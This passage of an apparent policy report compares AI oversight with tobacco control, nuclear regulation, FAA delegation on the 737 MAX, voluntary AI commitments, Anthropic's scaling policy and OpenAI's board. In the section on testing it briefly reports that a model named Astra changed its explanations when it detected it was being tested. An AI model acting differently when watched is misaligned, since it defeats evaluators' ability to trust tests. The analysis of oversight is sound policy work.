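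The University of Bath's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), which covers the United Kingdom, notes that tobacco companies may still respond to public consultations, even on tobacco control. It also found a good deal of contact between the industry and members of parliament. Government departments disclose their meetings with tobacco companies but give only limited details instead of full minutes, so a reader may learn that a company met a minister but not what it asked for. *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), also from the university, gives the country 45 points out of 100, down from 48 in 2023. A higher score means more evidence of interference.

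### What the rule has achieved

Most countries have done much less. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) used official reports, laws and other records to check 155 members of the treaty against 24 of the guidelines' recommendations. Two-thirds of these governments said they had taken measures under Article 5.3. But across all 155, only 16% of the recommendations were in place, even counting partial action on a recommendation as full. Much of this came from general rules on conflicts of interest or political donations that governments had introduced for other reasons. Measures adopted because of the treaty usually covered only the health ministry.

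The true figure may be somewhat higher, because official reports often lacked detail and only 15 of 104 governments replied when the team wrote to them for more information. More governments have acted since then. By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure, according to *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3*, though a single measure was enough for a country to be counted.

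The industry has also moved its lobbying to places where the rule is weak. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) compiles scores for 100 countries and finds that companies often turn to parliaments when they fail to persuade ministers. In Slovenia, members of parliament who wanted to delay plain cigarette packaging copied lobbyists' justifications into the notes to their bill. Uganda has written Article 5.3 into its own law, yet in 2025 a parliamentary committee there invited British American Tobacco to comment on tobacco taxes. Of the 90 countries with an earlier score, 46 had got worse and 34 had improved.

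Civil society groups in each country produce these scores from public information, and many of those groups campaign for tobacco control. The index also counts some policy results, such as weak laws, as signs of interference, so a bad score isn't clean evidence that interference causes weak laws. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years, and Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* attributes this largely to the repeal of a law to create a smoke-free generation, a tax cut that helped Philip Morris, and people moving between politics and lobbying.

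Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, tried to measure the effect by comparing the 2019 interference scores of 30 countries with later WHO ratings of their tobacco control. In their main result, a country with ten more points of interference scored about 0.9 points lower for tobacco control, on a scale from 6 to 29. Another table in the paper gives a smaller difference, one that would turn up by chance about one time in eight if there were no link. Of the seven components of the interference score, only the one for a government's own safeguards, which is the closest to Article 5.3, had a statistically significant link with stronger tobacco control. With seven tests, one such result isn't very surprising.

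Countries with more industry interference also had more daily smoking among men, but not among women. Taxes and advertising bans apply to both sexes, so something other than policy is probably involved. Comparing countries can't separate the effect of interference from the effects of other differences between, say, Finland and Indonesia.

Gilmore and colleagues call Article 5.3 an essential foundation for progress. But they also report that binding regulation in Britain sped up after 1991, well before the treaty existed, so it is hard to say how much the article has contributed. The internal documents are much better evidence than the statistics. They show that the industry used partnership to delay regulation, which is a good reason to refuse partnership even if nobody can say how many lives refusing it has saved.

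### The complaint that companies get no hearing

Gilmore and colleagues report that tobacco companies now argue they deserve a role in making policy because they sell e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. A reasonable version of this argument is that a business should be able to answer proposals that would damage it, and that officials who never talk to manufacturers may write rules that don't work.

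But the guidelines let companies speak. The Australian Department of Health's *Guidance for public officials on interacting with the tobacco industry* (2023) says it is not intended to prevent "legitimate and necessary engagement" for the purpose of regulation. Gilmore and colleagues, who want the industry kept out of policymaking, accept that governments may need to consult it about how to implement a policy. The companies lose private access and a share in the decision. Hauser wants roughly the same arrangement for AI companies, which could advise but not vote.

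Even a hearing can favour the better-prepared side. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes how Philip Morris approached a scientific committee whose report the US drug regulator had commissioned. On the advice of lawyers and consultants, the company stressed that all stakeholders should be involved. The committee agreed and invited it and other tobacco companies to share information. The companies delivered carefully prepared messages and were satisfied with the report that followed. Their satisfaction helps to explain why the guidelines prefer that regulators deal with the industry only when they need to, and on the record, though it doesn't prove that the committee got the science wrong.

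### How far AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies fund research on AI ethics much as tobacco companies funded research on health. They looked up the computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company. With student funding and past jobs included, 32 had some financial tie.

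These figures date from 2020 and cover four elite universities. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 out of 83 (58%) had received money directly. The share was the same for the ethics researchers, so there is no sign here that companies were singling out their potential critics. The money could still influence what people study. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't show any intention to manipulate research, since nobody has seen the technology companies' files, whereas courts opened the tobacco companies'. They also admit they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them.

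Gilmore and colleagues argue that the conflict of interest comes from the desire to maximise profit, which all companies share, and that the product only determines how much harm follows when governments ignore the conflict. They conclude that no industry should take part in making government policy that could affect its sales.

AI developers also have a conflict of interest over safety policy, but it is shallower than the tobacco industry's. Successful tobacco policy means that people buy fewer cigarettes, so the industry loses whenever the policy works. A successful AI safety policy could leave developers with just as many customers, and developers have their own reasons to avoid a model they can't control. The conflict is sharpest when a safety test would delay a release or a safeguard would make a product less useful. Those decisions are important, but they are only part of what a government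 might want to discuss with a developer.

A bigger difference is how much policymakers need the industry's knowledge. A health ministry can raise cigarette taxes, ban advertising and clear smoke from restaurants without learning anything from the manufacturers. But when the US National Cancer Institute tried to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco companies onto its planning committee. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the institute thought the companies had expertise it lacked and assumed they wanted safer cigarettes too. Most AI safety policy resembles the cigarette project, since it aims to make a product safe while people go on using it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will deceive its users needs access to the model, and often to the developer's logs and engineers. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly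 impossible without access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets, though they think legislation could force the companies to open them.

Cigarettes also have no benefit that regulators want to preserve, whereas most governments want the medical research, software and economic growth that AI may bring. Overly strict tobacco rules do little damage, but overly strict AI rules could delay a useful treatment, and regulators would need good information from developers to know that this was happening.

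The evidence against the two industries also differs. The case against the tobacco industry rests on millions of pages of its own documents and covers decades of deception by all the major companies. There is no comparable record for AI developers, some of which have published their own failures. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make internal documents public, but they would be evidence about only one company.

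### Which parts of the rule carry over

Disclosure of contacts is the tobacco-control measure that is easiest to apply to AI. Publishing who met whom and what the company asked for would cost little, and would expose some of the private dinners and briefings that interviewees described to Wei and colleagues. Britain's experience with tobacco suggests that the record has to include what was discussed at a meeting as well as its date. Governments would need an exception for details that could help an attacker.

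The limits on money and appointments can also apply to AI. Officials who decide on AI safety can work without accepting gifts from developers or owning shares in them, and a developer's employees can give evidence to an advisory committee without being members of it. The tobacco guidelines don't include a lifetime ban on hiring from the industry, which would be a mistake in AI because so few people understand these systems. Abdalla and Abdalla want academics to disclose all their funding, and they want anyone who studies the effects of technology on society to be financially independent of the companies. That independence is expensive because somebody else has to pay for the computing time.

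The rule that officials should meet industry only where strictly necessary would have to mean something different for AI, because testing a model may require daily contact with its developer for weeks. Officials could still use the rule to allow contact with engineers who explain a log file and refuse it to lobbyists who argue that regulation would be premature.

A general ban on voluntary agreements with AI developers would do harm at present. Where no law gives evaluators access to unreleased models, they can get it only by agreement with the developer, and without that access the government would know less. The narrower rule against accepting a voluntary code as a substitute for law suits AI much better. Britain relied on voluntary tobacco warnings for nearly two decades before making them compulsory, and a government that relies on developers' promises today could lose time in the same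 way.

AI policy would have to require more disclosure than the tobacco treaty does. A health ministry can do its job without a cigarette maker's trade secrets, so the guidelines could protect them. An AI developer's trade secrets include the model itself, its training records and the methods used to monitor it, which are what an overseer most needs to see.

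## Nuclear power and aviation: when the promoter or the maker is also the judge

Nobody can judge the safety of a reactor or an airliner without knowing in detail how it works, and the companies that build and run them have most of that knowledge. A health ministry, by contrast, can control smoking without help from cigarette makers' engineers. Governments also wanted the nuclear and aviation industries to grow. The United States and Japan both used to let the bodies that promoted nuclear power judge its safety, and the United States still lets aircraft makers' employees judge much of an aircraft's safety on behalf of the aviation regulator.

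### The agency that promoted reactors and judged them

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of encouraging private companies to build reactors, on top of running the nuclear weapons programme and protecting the public from radiation. The AEC's rules had to keep people safe without holding back a new industry, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* calls "a difficult goal to achieve". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the AEC's safety work.

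Suppose an AEC engineer in 1965 doubted that a reactor's emergency cooling would work. Another year of tests might protect the public but would delay a plant her own agency wanted built.

During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the AEC was too lax about radiation limits, reactor safety, plant sites and the environment. Companies were meanwhile building more and larger plants, and the arguments over emergency cooling became bitter. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should handle promotion and regulation. They presumably saw that safety approvals did little to reassure people living near the plants when they came from an agency that also promoted the industry.

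President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). One took over research and development and became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The other, the NRC, is an independent five-member commission whose only task is to regulate civilian nuclear activities. It writes the safety rules, licenses and inspects plants, and can shut them down.

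In a blog post about its own founding, the NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible. The split didn't prevent accidents, however. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and in 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, though without a major release of radiation. The NRC began paying much more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that can grow into large accidents only after that accident. The split had removed one reason for leniency, but a regulator with no stake in the industry can still worry about the wrong risks.

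### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept promotion and regulation together for much longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate. Its ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors, two lawyers and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In 2012 they concluded that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, and that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. They traced the root causes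 to the organisations and the regulatory system rather than to the competence of particular individuals, according to beSpacific's *Report*.

The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions. Regulators also told the power companies that they need not prepare for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. Japan had left most measures against severe accidents to the companies' own initiative, so there were few legal limits on how lenient NISA could be.

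The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It belongs administratively to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners decide independently. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. Unlike NISA, the authority can make existing plants meet new standards. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because the owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. But most of the authority's first staff came from NISA, since few other people in Japan knew how to inspect a reactor.

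American AI policy has a similar problem. The government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business.

### How Boeing's employees certify for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before it can carry passengers. For more than 50 years it has let company employees do part of the work, as regulators in other countries also do. The present system dates from 2005, and the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, explains how it works:

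1. The FAA authorises a manufacturer to act on its behalf.
2. The manufacturer picks some of its employees as "authorized representatives". Boeing had about 1,500 of them when it developed the 737 MAX, and it paid and supervised them all.
3. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which tasks to delegate. It should keep anything novel or critical to safety and hand over the routine work.
4. On a delegated task, a representative examines the tests and inspections and decides whether the design complies with the regulations.
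5. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the certificate if it is satisfied.

Before 2005 the FAA itself appointed the individual engineers who represented it, and each had a regular contact at the agency. The new system put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly so that the experts would get fewer questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system lacked that check.

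### What the representatives knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. So Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. In October 2018, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, until the pilots lost control. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

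Several representatives had known about parts of the problem. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on unexpectedly and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found that four representatives knew about this test but found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

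In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to present it as an addition to an older system. A representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the people at the meeting had decided to keep using the name MCAS. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into the second question, found no "real requirement violation", and made minor changes. The FAA did not hear about either concern.

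Much of this silence broke no rule, because the representatives had no general duty to report what they learned. Pressure from their employer may also have contributed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the representatives did raise the most serious problems internally. They seem to have thought their duty to the FAA was to check the design against the regulations, and there was no regulation specific to MCAS.

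The FAA also delegated too much of the work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An international team of regulators, reviewing the case at the FAA's request, found that the delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the agency had originally kept for itself. The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, so each engineer had to oversee about 60 representatives while doing certification work.

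Even the decisions the FAA kept for itself went wrong when it lacked the facts. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

Some of the FAA's own managers were lenient too. The committee says they overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification branch thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to. Still, the committee's examples suggest that safety officials may not be independent of a company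 even when it doesn't pay them.

### The defence of delegation

The committee's Democratic staff blamed excessive delegation, but a panel of aviation experts appointed by the transportation secretary after the crashes was much less critical. It reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process on the MAX and that delegation was not broken, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*. The panel made 29 recommendations but opposed any step that would "systematically dismantle" the system, FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reported.

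The two inquiries looked at different evidence. The expert panel considered Boeing's emails outside its remit, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. The House committee's staff received about 600,000 pages of records and heard from whistleblowers, which is how they learned what the representatives had known. The panel's findings are therefore a better guide to whether the written procedure makes sense than to how people behaved under it.

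In February 2021 the transportation department's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But he found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. If both followed the process and the FAA still approved MCAS, the process had a serious gap.

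Supporters of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record. Airlines in the United States had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. The FAA says deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over 20 years. Delegation was in place throughout, so it is at least compatible with very safe flying.

The safety record is weaker evidence about the version of delegation that failed. Safety began improving well before 2005, while the FAA still appointed its own designees. Better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation must also have contributed. The figures cover only American airlines, so they exclude both MAX crashes, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. The House committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

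The practical case for delegation is stronger. A Boeing engineer who has worked on flight controls for 20 years knows things about the aircraft that an inspector would need months to learn. To take back all the work of 1,500 representatives, the FAA would have to hire a great many engineers, probably from Boeing. Delegating routine tasks leaves the agency's few experts free to work on something like MCAS. On the MAX, though, delegation grew to cover the novel and critical work as well.

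### What the 2020 law changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers still choose their representatives, but the FAA must approve each new one. The law makes it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with representatives' work, and it gives them FAA advisers they can consult directly. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the assessment of a critical system.

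These changes address much of what went wrong with MCAS. Under the new rules, Boeing would have had to disclose the system, and the FAA would have had to check the four-second assumption itself. But Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its representatives to protect them better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

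Two months after the law passed, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still doubted, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's representatives. Ending delegation wouldn't have fully solved the problem either, because a manufacturer can influence a test without having an official role in it. The FAA said it would delegate none of the review needed to return the MAX to service, yet investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

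### The price of a separate regulator

A regulator whose only job is safety gets the blame for accidents and little credit for what an industry achieves, so it has a reason to be slow. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of this kind of delay. According to the order, the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so long reviews bring in more fees, and only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

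Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, don't fit the complaint very well, because construction delayed them more than the NRC did. The NRC took about four years to license them, which is slow, but the owners then needed more than eleven years to bring the first one into service. In Japan, most of the reactors that existed before the accident have never restarted. The reasons include the new authority's strictness, lawsuits, local opposition and the cost of upgrading old plants. With those reactors shut, the country has had to import more fuel.

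Caution is expensive, but lax approval can be too. The MAX, Boeing's best-selling aircraft, stayed grounded in the United States for about 20 months, far longer than a proper review of one piece of software would have taken.

Political pressure can also weaken a separate regulator. Wellock and Boyle describe how the NRC survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. The 1974 split protected the regulator from the agency that promoted reactors, but it offers little protection from a president who wants to expand nuclear power.

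### The five questions before and after

| | US nuclear (1974 split) | Japanese nuclear (2012) | US aircraft (2020 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the judge? | The president, with the Senate's consent, before and after | Before: the industry ministry. After: the prime minister, with parliament's consent | Before: Boeing chose its representatives. After: the FAA must also approve new ones |
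| Who pays? | Before: taxpayers. After: taxpayers at first, now mostly plant owners through compulsory fees | Taxpayers, before and after | Boeing pays the representatives, before and after |
| What may the judge see? | Plants and their records, before and after | Before: plants, mostly at scheduled inspections. After: inspectors may enter at any time | Before: representatives saw a great deal, and the FAA saw what reached it. After: Boeing must disclose critical systems |
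| What may the judge publish? | Before: the AEC held back some safety studies. After: the NRC publishes most inspection reports | Before: the ministry controlled publication. After: the authority holds most meetings in public | Representatives publish nothing, before and after |
| What can the judge stop? | Construction and operation, before and after | Before: little power to make old plants meet new standards. After: it can refuse a restart | The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet, before and after |

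Before the reforms, the AEC and the FAA had the power to stop an unsafe design. The AEC had a reason not to use it, and the FAA often didn't know that it should. A law that lets a government block a dangerous AI model could fail for either reason.

Like a restaurant's licence fee, the NRC's fees are compulsory and don't depend on what the inspectors find. A Boeing representative, by contrast, depends on Boeing for promotion.

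### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Engineers have developed detailed aviation standards over decades. The FAA can ask whether a failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and Boeing can calculate an answer, though a wrong assumption about pilots can make it wrong. AI has no such limit for deception, and nobody can reliably calculate in advance how often a model will deceive people. A developer's employee acting as an authorized representative would have no detailed standards to check the model against. She would have to rely much more on her own judgment, so her independence would matter more.

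AI development also moves much faster. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 and received its certificate in 2017, even though most of the design had already flown for years. AI developers release new models every few months. A four-year NRC licensing review would outlast several generations of models, and even the 18 months that Trump's order allows would be too long. This pace favours leaving more of the checking to people already working inside the developer, but it also gives a small government office less time to notice what they have missed.

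Testing is also harder for AI. OpenAI found that Astra's written explanations changed when it detected that it was being tested, whereas a faulty sensor behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Airlines also operate millions of similar flights a year, so a dangerous design eventually shows up in the accident figures, though in the MAX's case only after people had died. Many AI failures leave no physical evidence, and the developer may be the only one who can find them in its logs.

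Despite its faults, the FAA's system is stronger than AI oversight. A Boeing employee who represents the FAA acts under federal law, and the agency can take back the delegated work and ground the aircraft. Safety staff at AI developers in the United States mostly judge models on the company's authority, and the self-policing in the White House Accord wouldn't change that. If the government gave some of those employees a legal duty like that of the FAA's representatives, the MAX case suggests it should include reporting anything that might change the regulator's mind, whether or not a rule already covers it.

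## Company pledges and company boards

A developer that sets its own safety limits can also drop them. If it does, outsiders can complain and its board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Both safeguards have been tested since 2023.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced another eight signatories that September, and Apple signed the following year.

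The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, using outside testers as well as their own, and to tell governments and one another what they learned about risks. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards. Their other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each model, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

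The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described safety before release as a duty, but nobody had the job of checking that companies fulfilled it. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

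Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the commitments' original wording. One question was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

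The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits their other results, because the other five companies earned at most two points out of three, so the average can't be above 21%.

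The commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws scored only slightly better, at 34%. This is surprising, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, information they also use in advertising. The labelling commitment had the highest score, 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and received most of the points for it automatically.

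The study counts only what companies had published by the end of 2024. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it is sensible for companies to keep some security details secret. The scoring also took a lot of judgment, since the two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, and random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce agreement on about half. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had made a difference, because the company might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after a pledge, what they did to fulfil it.

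### Grades for safety practice in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies made any promises. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, then sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

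Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France failed. No company got above a D+ for its plans to keep control of far more capable systems.

These grades are hard to check because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed. None of the three failing companies answered the survey, which may partly explain their grades. Companies score higher on one indicator for answering the survey, and on another for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

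The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This finding doesn't depend on anyone's grading, because the companies' policies are public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it.

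### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat is unusually easy to follow because the company publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) borrowed the idea of safety levels from biology laboratories. It defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how much harm a model could do, and attached safeguards to each. ASL-3, for instance, covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack. Before releasing one, Anthropic would need strong protection against misuse and enough security that criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights.

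Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready. The company added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one.

The promise had an escape clause, however. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces the clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Few outsiders noticed, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically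 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Some rules also changed shortly before they would have become inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason for the second change was that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but Anthropic could make the change without approval from anyone outside the company.

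Anthropic has also disclosed lapses that outsiders would probably never have found. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to delay in only two situations, and only for models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

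If Anthropic builds such a model and can't make a strong argument that it is safe, whether it has promised to wait depends on its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it has promised to wait until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments for their models, it has promised to wait until it matches them. If a careless competitor is a few weeks behind, it has promised no delay. Anthropic decides which of these situations it is in. It remains free to pause in other cases and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

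Anthropic offered more openness in return. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. One goal was to automate the search for ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to find them at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early, based on a comparison it ran itself.

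Anthropic's chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. An outside review is compulsory only if the assessment covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can also ask for an outside review.

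Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

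In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added a practical reason: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The strictest security that the old policy might have required was also more than any single company could provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

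Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean an expensive pause. They were critical at first but came to think that an honest description of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra openness, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

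Other critics feel misled. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* but accepts that the company let people believe it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company was bound to pause, usually when he complained that it was speeding up AI development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he thinks the company should never have made the promise if it wasn't ready to keep it, but he gives Anthropic credit for breaking it openly rather than quietly just before a release.

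The argument from competition is reasonable, but Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and people trusted the company more for making it. If a promise to stop lapses when a careless rival catches up, it gives the least protection when the danger is greatest. The old policy did help where the burden was bearable. By Anthropic's account, it pushed the company to build better filters against biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

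If competition is the obstacle, the solution has to apply to every developer. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, where it recommends that third parties decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is adequate. Williams and Freund think the company should therefore lobby harder for regulation.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

A board could in principle hold a company to its limits even when the chief executive wants to drop them. OpenAI's board had more formal power to do this than almost any other. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity, and when it needed more money it set up a company under the charity's control. The charity's directors had a legal duty to its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. They had no duty to maximise profits, and OpenAI warned investors to regard their money as something like a donation.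 The directors could dismiss the chief executive without shareholders' approval.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, who was also a director, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples in public.

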